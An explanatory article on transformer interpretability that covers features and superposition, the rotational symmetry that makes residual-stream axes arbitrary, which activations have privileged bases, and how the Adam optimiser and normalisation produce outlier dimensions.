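# Privileged axes and superposition in transformer activations

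## Activations, neurons and features: what the argument is about

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its intermediate results are lists of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of them. This would be much easier if each number stood for one recognisable thing, such as French text or mentions of dogs. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. One is that the main list has a symmetry, so no individual position in it is special. The other is *superposition*, which means that a network can store more concepts than it has numbers if most of the concepts are rare.

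### Axes and directions

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a network holds for one token at one point in its computation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a main activation vector of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its activations, to improve its predictions. Any meaning a position in the vector has comes from this process, since engineers don't assign one.

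An activation vector with two numbers is easier to picture than one with 4,096. It can be drawn as a point on graph paper, where each number is the point's position along one *axis*, horizontal or vertical. A *direction* is any arrow from the origin, so the axes are two of infinitely many directions. The vector's position along any other direction is its dot product with an arrow of length one in that direction, calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

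Suppose a network marks French text by adding the vector (3, 4) and marks a mention of a dog by adding the perpendicular vector (−4, 3). A French text with no dog in it sits at (3, 4), an English text about a dog at (−4, 3), and a French text about a dog at (−1, 7). Their horizontal coordinates are 3, −4 and −1, which don't clearly show which texts are French. Projecting onto (0.6, 0.8), the unit vector in the French direction, gives 5, 0 and 5. The network therefore represents French cleanly, although neither axis measures French alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a 45-degree rotation, after which both axes respond to both properties and no information is lost.

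### One layer of a transformer

The central object in a transformer is the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Call it r. It starts out as an embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then makes two additions:

r ← r + attention (from r at this token and at earlier ones)

r ← r + MLP (from r at this token only)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the whole sum: at any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP block so far. Layers add and never overwrite, so a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, saw hints that some neurons do this. They describe the stream as a communication channel, which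 does no processing of its own. (The network also rescales r before each read, a step known as layer normalisation, which the formulas here leave out.)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier token it can read from. It then reads information from those tokens' streams in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how the word "it" can pick up information from a noun twenty words earlier.

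The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. In its classic form it computes

h = σ(W_in r)

and then adds W_out h to the stream, leaving aside some constants. Each row of the matrix W_in is a direction in the residual stream, and multiplying by W_in takes the dot product of r with every row. The function σ then acts on each of the results separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The coordinates of h, after σ, are the *neurons*. Each neuron has a column in W_out, and the block adds that column to the stream, scaled by the neuron's value.

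A neuron whose row in W_in is (0.6, 0.8) would take the value 5 on both of the French texts above and 0 on the English one. It detects French in a single step, although French lies along neither axis of the residual stream. We still call the coordinates of the stream "axes" and use "neuron" only for the coordinates of h, because σ acts on each coordinate of h separately and nothing comparable happens in the stream.

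The hidden layer is also much wider than the stream. Elhage and colleagues say it usually has four neurons for every axis of the stream. They calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for each axis of the stream they write to.

Most current models use a gated version of the MLP, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It has two input matrices instead of one:

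h = σ(W_gate r) ⊙ (W_up r)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so each neuron is now the product of two readings of the stream, one of which acts as a gate on the other. Since the second reading can have either sign, a gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and its positive and negative values need not represent the same kind of thing. Shazeer compared versions with equal numbers of weights, cutting the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to offset the weights added by the third matrix. The SwiGLU variant had a prediction error on held-out text (log-perplexity) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for plain ReLU. He had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

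Many recent models go further and replace the single MLP with a set of them, called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 256 such MLPs in a layer and runs nine of them for each token, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. Each MLP has its own matrices and neurons, so the account above still holds for each. The account is harder to apply when the residual stream itself changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model that carries several residual streams in parallel and mixes them between layers, although each layer still receives a single vector of the ordinary size. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly.

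### What researchers mean by a feature

Researchers hope to find *features* in these vectors. A feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) highlights a famous one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to text about the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

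"Feature" is harder to define. The current theory of superposition comes largely from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they found no satisfactory definition. They offer three working definitions and find fault with each.

The loosest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because *cat* and *car* look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features, yet all three would count. It would also make counting features pointless, since there are infinitely many functions of any input.

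A narrower definition, which counts only properties that people can understand as features, seems too strict. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical property that nobody has a concept for yet. It would be strange to deny that this property is a feature just because people don't understand it yet.

Elhage and colleagues had an odder definition in mind as they wrote, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They called this "slightly circular", and it is, because it defines what a small network represents by referring to the neurons of a hypothetical larger one, and assumes that with enough room each feature would get its own neuron. They were not strongly committed to the definition and thought it a mistake to settle on any definition too early.

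Four years later, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts whether some concept is present and has a causal effect on it. The causal condition is useful because it can be tested. Pushing the feature up or down should change the model's behaviour to match, so a property that researchers can read from the activations but that doesn't affect the output would fail. The definition still depends heavily on the word "concept", which the survey explains as a distinct and reusable unit of information. That explanation gives no procedure for counting concepts, which is a problem because "more features than dimensions" is a claim about a count. Experimenters know how many features a toy experiment has because they make them up, but nobody has a list of the features in a real language model.

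### The linear picture

Most of the argument assumes a particular way for features to sit inside a vector. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature i has a *feature direction* w_i, and when the feature is present the network adds that direction to the activations, scaled by the feature's value f_i. The activation vector is then a sum:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … = Σ f_i w_i

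Here h can be any activation vector, such as the residual stream or the hidden layer of an MLP. In the graph-paper example, the French feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the dog feature has the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both features have the value 5 on a French text about a dog. Multiplying each direction by 5 and adding the results gives (−1, 7), as before.

"Linear" describes only this last step, from feature values to activations. The layers that compute a feature's value can do so in an arbitrarily complicated and nonlinear way. For example, whether a text is French is not a weighted sum of its letters.

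The best-known evidence that features are directions is older than the transformer. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, and subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. There is also reason to expect this in transformers, because an MLP begins by taking dot products, so the next layer can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feature stored nonlinearly would take more than one. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all concepts are represented as directions, and the weak form is that some are. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form, but also enough counterexamples that they call the hypothesis a useful approximation.

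The sum in the formula can have more terms than there are axes. One can draw five arrows on graph paper, but only two of them can be at right angles to each other, so a reading along one arrow will also pick up a little of whatever lies along the others. This false signal is called *interference*.

### Rare features, and two ways of looking for directions

How much harm interference does depends on how often features occur together, and therefore on how sparse they are. A feature is *sparse* if it is absent on most inputs, and p is the probability that it is present. Most properties of text are sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. Being part of a noun is not sparse, because nouns are common. If two features each have a p of one in a thousand and occur independently, both are present on about one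 token in a million.

The value of p depends on both the feature and the data. French is a sparse feature in a collection of mostly English web pages, but not in the archive of a Paris newspaper. A rare feature can still be important. For example, when a text is in French, the language affects nearly every word the model predicts.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the two main tools researchers use to find directions, not just inspect axes. It takes a large collection of activation vectors and finds the direction along which they vary the most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Because all the directions are at right angles to each other, PCA can't find more of them than there are axes.

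A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to write each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the vector has axes, and the directions need not be orthogonal. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was found with an SAE.

Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing influences on whether features line up with neurons. If the network treats its axes differently from other directions (they call this a privileged basis), training tends to line features up with the axes. But if there are more features than neurons, they cannot all line up. Each of these conditions might hold in one part of a transformer and fail in another. To know whether a tool is needed, we therefore have to find out whether the axes of an activation vector mean anything and, where they do, whether training gives each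 concept its own neuron.

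## The symmetry argument: why residual-stream axes are arbitrary

### What a privileged basis is

A basis is a set of axes for writing vectors as numbers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called a basis *privileged* if some aspect of the architecture makes features more likely to line up with its axes. Their main example was an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately.

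A year later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues explained the opposite case with a symmetry. If you multiply all of a model's word embeddings by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The model makes the same predictions, but the embeddings have different coordinates. If the third coordinate used to mean something, it no longer does.

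Training can also favour some axes where the architecture doesn't, so a privileged basis is better defined as a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. The symmetry argument applies only to the architecture.

### Rotating the residual stream

The same cancellation works for a whole transformer. Take an orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. Now sort the model's matrices by what they do to the residual stream. The embedding, the output matrix of each attention head and the W_out of each MLP write to it. The input matrices of the attention heads and MLPs read from it, and so does the unembedding W_U, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Multiply every writing matrix by R on the left and every reading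 matrix by Rᵀ on the right, and follow one token through the new model:

1. The embedding is rotated, so the stream starts out as Rr where it used to be r.
2. The first MLP reads (W_in Rᵀ)(Rr) = W_in r. These are the numbers it had before, so its neurons h = σ(W_in r) have the same values too.
3. The MLP writes (R W_out)h. Adding this to the stream gives Rr + R W_out h = R(r + W_out h), which is the old result, rotated.
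4. Attention works the same way. Each head reads the same numbers as before and writes a rotated version of its old output.
5. After the last layer, the unembedding computes (W_U Rᵀ)(Rr) = W_U r, so every next-token score is unchanged.

The nonlinear function σ does not break the rotational symmetry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rotation cancels before σ acts and returns only through the output matrix.

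In the graph-paper example, a French text sat at (3, 4), an English text about a dog at (−4, 3), and a French text about a dog at (−1, 7). Let R be the rotation that sends (x, y) to (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). It moves the three texts to (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). The French neuron's row of weights changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), and its value on a French text is still 5. Both models give the same output on every input, but the new model's first axis measures French and its second measures dogs, while neither axis in the old model measured anything recognisable.

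Training depends only on a model's outputs, so it doesn't favor the readable version, and few of the possible rotations are readable. In a space with d axes, a feature with a randomly chosen direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. Llama-3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 axes, so each coordinate gets about 1/64 of the feature's size.

A training run produces one particular set of weights, and the rotated copies are hypothetical. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, grant that the geometry of those weights is a real fact about them. But a property that differs between two copies with identical outputs isn't a property of the function the model computes, so anyone who finds it in one training run still has to show that it appears in others. I think this is the right way to read the symmetry argument, which shows that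 the architecture gives us no reason to expect residual axes to be meaningful but doesn't prove that none are.

### What normalisation changes

The derivation left out normalisation, which rescales r before each read. Without normalisation, R need not be a rotation and can be replaced by any invertible matrix M, with M⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how each kind of normalisation restricts the choice of matrix.

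RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides r by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Rotating r doesn't change its length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. Stretching r along one axis can change that number by different amounts for different vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (−8, 3), which have lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm then shrinks the second vector more than the first, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can correct both.

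The learned scales, one for each axis, can be absorbed into the reading matrix W_in. Multiplying each coordinate by its own scale is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix G, and multiplication by W_in comes next, so one can store W_in G as the new reading matrix and drop the scales. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that after this step any orthogonal matrix leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

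Only rotations of the residual stream leave the model's behavior unchanged, which helps the study of superposition. Rotations preserve angles, so two feature directions overlap by the same amount in every rotated version of the model, even though the axes are arbitrary. If stretching were also allowed, one could make two overlapping directions perpendicular without changing what the model does.

LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, which interferes with rotations. The French text at (3, 4) has an average of 3.5 and becomes (−0.5, 0.5), while its rotated version (5, 0) becomes (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from all others.

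This is a small exception. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) isn't an axis, and it makes the same angle with every axis. Any rotation that leaves it in place is still allowed, and in a model with 4,096 axes, such rotations can mix the axes thoroughly. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the exception by changing each writing matrix so that what it adds to the stream already has a mean of zero. LayerNorm then has no mean to subtract, so RMSNorm can replace it and all rotations are allowed again.

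### Rotating a trained model

The derivation shows that the axes are arbitrary in exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that rounding might lead models to rely on particular axes, because adding a large number to a small one loses precision and a model could benefit from keeping them in separate coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by rotating a real model.

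The researchers trained a language model with a normalisation step that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale for the whole vector. They then multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices, as in the derivation. Such rotations raised the test loss slightly on average, but the change was negligible compared with the total loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), and much smaller than the difference between models trained from different random starting weights. So the finished model didn't depend on its axes, even though some of them carried unusually large values, which the researchers provisionally attributed to the Adam optimiser.

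In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues use the symmetry to make models smaller. They rotate the activations onto their principal components and delete the components with the least variance. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks it got no extra training for.

Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, benefits from rotation for a different reason. The largest coordinate of a vector sets the spacing between the values that the format can represent, so one very large coordinate leaves little precision for the rest. A suitable rotation can spread that coordinate across the others. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length and half the maximum. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run language models with four-bit numbers. The choice of rotation matters here because such coarse rounding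 acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry.

### Do separately trained models differ by a rotation?

If nothing in the architecture fixes the rotation, two models trained from different random starting weights should end up with different rotations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine differently initialized copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 residual axes.

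McCann ran the same text through two copies and collected their activation vectors at the same layer. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes, a standard calculation, to find the rotation that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to the other. To test the rotation, McCann used a sparse autoencoder trained on the first copy to reconstruct the activations of the second. The score was explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the mean. Without the rotation, the average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and with it they ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

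The rotations were also about as large as random ones. The size of a rotation R here is its distance from the identity matrix I, which is the square root of the summed squares of the entries of R − I. For a random rotation in d dimensions this distance is close to √(2d), or 32.00 when d is 512, and McCann's rotations averaged 31.99. The coordinates moved even within one training run, with a distance of 16.81 between an early checkpoint and the final one.

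I take this as fairly good evidence that separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. McCann's larger claim, that they compute the same function up to a rotation, is less well supported, because a high reconstruction score is easier to get than it seems. On a two-layer toy model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly worse than the 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from another copy. A high score is therefore mostly evidence that the overall spread of the activations matches, and only weak evidence about individual features.

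Individual features matched much less closely. McCann measured whether each autoencoder feature was active on the same tokens in both Pythia copies. The average correlation at each layer was between 0.01 and 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. The weights matched even less well. In the toy model, McCann searched for a combination of symmetries that would turn one copy's weights into another's, and the smallest remaining error was about 280 times the threshold set in advance, which exact rotated copies would have met.

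One of McCann's measurements is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, nearly all the directions in one Pythia copy's autoencoder had a close match in another copy's, with an average cosine above 0.9 at most layers. If the copies differed by a random rotation, the best match among a few thousand directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the directions the autoencoder writes agree while those it reads are rotated, but both use the same coordinates, so I don't think this explains the close matches. A more mundane possibility is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of these barely moved. McCann tested no model larger than 70 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the result holds for large models.

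### Why MLP neurons are different

To rotate the hidden layer of an MLP, one would replace W_in with R W_in and W_out with W_out Rᵀ. This time the nonlinearity σ sits between the two matrices, so the outputs stay the same only if rotating and then applying σ gives the same result as applying σ and then rotating.

With ReLU, the order matters. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither coordinate is negative. Rotating back then returns (1, −1), so ReLU has had no effect. ReLU sets negative coordinates along the hidden layer's axes to zero, and a rotation changes which coordinates are negative.

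*GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) describes a second obstacle in gated MLPs, which multiply two readings of the stream coordinate by coordinate. Rotating the readings before multiplying them generally gives a different result from rotating their product. For example, if both readings are (1, −1), their product is (1, 1), which becomes (0, 1.41) when rotated by 45 degrees. If both readings are rotated first, each becomes (1.41, 0) and their product is (2, 0). A gated layer would therefore have special axes even without an activation function.

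Bento and Seabra rotate the neuron activations anyway, because they want to round them to few bits. They can build the reverse rotation into the output matrix, but without the symmetry, the model has to perform the rotation itself as an extra multiplication every time it runs. At the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, this adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the time the MLP block takes.

Neurons can still be reordered if the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out are reordered to match. With ReLU, a neuron's row in W_in can also be multiplied by any positive number c and its column in W_out divided by c, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x). GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, doesn't allow this. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that gated MLPs allow the same rescaling between W_up and the output matrix, as long as the gate stays fixed. There c can also be negative, so both the sign and the size of a gated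 neuron's value are matters of convention, and a neuron with a value of 10 doesn't necessarily matter more than one with a value of 1. None of these changes mixes neurons, so each neuron still responds to the same things after being moved or rescaled.

### Attention heads and rotary encoding

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. These vectors often have 64 or 128 numbers each. The dot product of the current token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors and multiplies it by its output matrix.

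Value vectors have no special axes. Softmax acts on the attention scores, not on the coordinates of the values, and averaging commutes with any linear map. So one can multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse without changing the head's output. No normalisation step between the two matrices restricts the choice. Bento and Seabra can therefore build their rotation of the value vectors entirely into the weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. Values from different heads can't be mixed, because each head averages with its own attention weights.

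Queries and keys used to have the same freedom, because their dot products stay the same if one multiplies every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of its transpose. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues listed both as having no privileged basis. That was correct for their models, which added position vectors before computing the queries and keys. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair rotates by one radian per token, and each later pair rotates more slowly. The angles affect the dot product only through their difference, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

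This makes the pairs special. Mixing a coordinate from a fast pair with one from a slow pair would change how the score depends on distance, and no fixed change to the keys could compensate. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that, except for a negligible set of unusual weights, the only changes left for queries and keys are to rotate and rescale each pair separately. Because each pair can be rotated, neither coordinate within it is special. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for an arbitrary matrix.

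Because each pair can be rescaled separately, the angle between two keys can change without changing what the model computes, unlike the angle between two features in the residual stream. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

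### Which activations have special axes

The attention weights themselves have special axes because each weight belongs to a particular token. The same goes for the model's input tokens and its next-token scores. Adding these gives the following list for a standard transformer.

| Activation | What one can change without changing the outputs | Does the architecture make axes special? |
|---|---|---|
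| Residual stream, including what each block adds to it | Any rotation | No |
| MLP neurons | Their order, and in some designs their scale | Yes |
| Value vectors in one head | Any invertible map | No |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible map | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Rotation and scale within each pair | Pairs only |
| Attention weights | Nothing, as each belongs to a token | Yes |
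| Input tokens and next-token scores | Nothing, as each position is a token | Yes |

The neurons of an MLP have special axes, but its output W_out h, which goes into the residual stream, has none. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in practice because circuits (the sets of components that researchers use to explain a behaviour) turn out far smaller when built from neurons than from MLP outputs.

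Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. In 2021, they had three reasons to be optimistic about MLP neurons: the activation function, the ratio of about four neurons to each residual axis, and the fact that information can bypass the neurons. They still found most neurons hard to interpret. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

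## Why trained models show preferred axes anyway

Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that a few axes in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those on any other axis, whereas the symmetry argument predicts that a large feature in the residual stream will spread thinly over all the axes. They also found that these outlier dimensions grow with model size. Researchers had described such dimensions as early as 2021, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

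Whatever these large values represent, something must be breaking the symmetry for them to line up with axes. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2023 paper in which they rotated a trained model.

### The kurtosis test

Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual axes. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the axes on which any value had a magnitude above 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such axes.

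The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values in a list are. For numbers x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴. A Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3. If you draw 1,280 numbers from a Gaussian and replace one with a value 20 times the standard deviation, the kurtosis rises to about 74.

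If a residual stream has no special axes, its activations should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian. Without special axes, each feature direction is a random direction. Drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length one gives a random direction, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of each feature direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample. An activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, and a sum of scaled Gaussians is also Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. The average was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

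A kurtosis above 3 is good evidence that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that none are, since the features' values might be Gaussian. We also can't tell from kurtosis whether the axes mean anything, because one huge coordinate is enough to make it high, even if the other 1,279 are arbitrary.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Outliers appear even without LayerNorm, which seemed a likely cause because it doesn't treat all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with rotation-invariant normalisation instead. It performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result with several kinds of normalisation, including one with no learned scales.

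Rounding was the other possible cause. The finished model worked equally well after a rotation, but rounding might still have favoured the axes during training, when the computer calculates gradients (the numbers that indicate how the loss would change with each weight). To check this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back, so the layers all computed in one coordinate system while the stream used another. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared coordinates.

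Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the model with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computing. If rounding in the stream had caused them, they should have stayed in the stream's coordinates. The model with independent rotations showed only slight traces of them, mostly in early layers. So the outliers appear in the coordinates in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

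### Why suspicion falls on Adam

This left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient g from the weights w. Adam, the standard choice for language models for nearly a decade, instead makes the update

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. Adam does this for every weight separately, so a weight with small gradients still takes steps of a reasonable size.

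Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them along (3, 4), up to sign. Adam's first step divides each number by its own size and moves along (1, 1). Now use the rotation from the graph-paper example, which turns (3, 4) into (5, 0). Adam moves along (1, 0) in the new coordinates, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old ones, so its step has changed even though the problem is the same. Gradient descent moves along (5, 0), which is (3, 4) in the old coordinates, so its step is unchanged. This property is called *rotation equivariance*. Since the random starting weights don't favour any axis, a rotation-equivariant optimiser cannot produce a preference for one.

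Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but didn't claim to have proved it. The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, reviews such a comparison, using a model with only 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) quickly passed 100 with Adam and stayed around zero with SGD. But the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss with SGD, so the comparison would take a lot of compute for larger models.

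He and colleagues changed Adam more gradually. A larger ε makes the denominators of different weights more alike, and this reduced the outliers. They also tried SOAP, which rotates the weights into coordinates calculated from the gradients, runs Adam there and rotates back. On a 125-million-parameter model, their version of kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam, 43.6 with a larger ε and 5.1 with SOAP. (Their version compares the typical size of each axis across inputs, and is 1 when all axes are equally large.)

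Normalisation does matter. When He and colleagues removed the standard normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 12.0 with Adam, and to 1.2 with SOAP. They concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately. This is compatible with the earlier elimination, because a normalisation step that treats all rotations alike can't pick out an axis itself but can still make it easier for Adam to do so.

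They also have a partial explanation of how outliers grow. Take the activation vectors of n tokens, scaled so that the average squared coordinate is 1. Let r_α be the vector of token α, and let x_i be the list of values on axis i across all the tokens. Then

n²d · kurtosis + Σ_{i≠j} (x_i · x_j)² = Σ_{α,β} (r_α · r_β)²

The right side depends only on how similar the tokens' vectors are, so a rotation doesn't change it. When the vectors are very similar, the right side is large, so the left side must be too, either through a few outlier axes or through correlations between axes. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme kurtosis, above 1,000, also had the most similar token vectors. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes the total into the outlier term, while SOAP spreads it over the correlations. However,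 that work is about image compression, and He and colleagues say their own argument is not fully rigorous.

### What Adam gains from the axes

Adam seems to benefit from the ordinary coordinates. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that it trained transformers less well in randomly rotated coordinates (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*). In the 2024 preprint, rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 16% and that of a small image transformer by 96%. Rotating only the weights that feed into the same neuron did no harm. A rotation calculated from the gradients made training faster, so the ordinary coordinates are not the best available for Adam.

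Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, and their rotated models trained as well as the original. Rotating all the weights also mixes weights from different layers, so the two results need not conflict. Neither shows that the outliers themselves help.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) isolates Adam's dependence on coordinates more cleanly. Singh made pairs of small transformers that differed only by a rotation of each head's queries and keys, which left the attention scores unchanged, and trained each pair on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order. After one step with Adam, the two models' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as when Singh instead changed the starting weights by a tiny random amount. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. With SGD, the two models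 remained equivalent up to rounding error.

Singh also proves that an optimiser cannot be rotation-equivariant in this sense if it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately. This rules out Adam and relatives such as RMSProp and Lion. A variant of Adam that uses a single shared v for all weights is rotation-equivariant, but it needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data in a matrix-recovery problem. Singh's experiments concern rotations inside attention heads, so they show that Adam's solution depends on coordinates that the loss ignores, but they don't show that Adam causes outliers in the residual stream.

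### Newer optimisers

Adam is no longer the only choice for large models. Zhipu AI used an optimiser called Muon to train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and factors it as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. It then uses UVᵀ as the update, which makes all the strengths equal. Rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way.

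Muon might therefore remove the outliers. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
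| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, one normalisation scale for all axes, and an extra matrix next to the embeddings | 0.04 |

Muon alone made little difference as long as Adam still trained the embeddings. The extra matrix in the last set-up mixes the axes, which keeps outliers in the embeddings from passing into the stream. Engineers can merge this matrix into the embeddings after training. The normalisation scales probably matter because they are separate parameters tied to particular axes during training, although they can be absorbed into the next matrix afterwards. The full recipe kept the model free of outliers over a trillion tokens.

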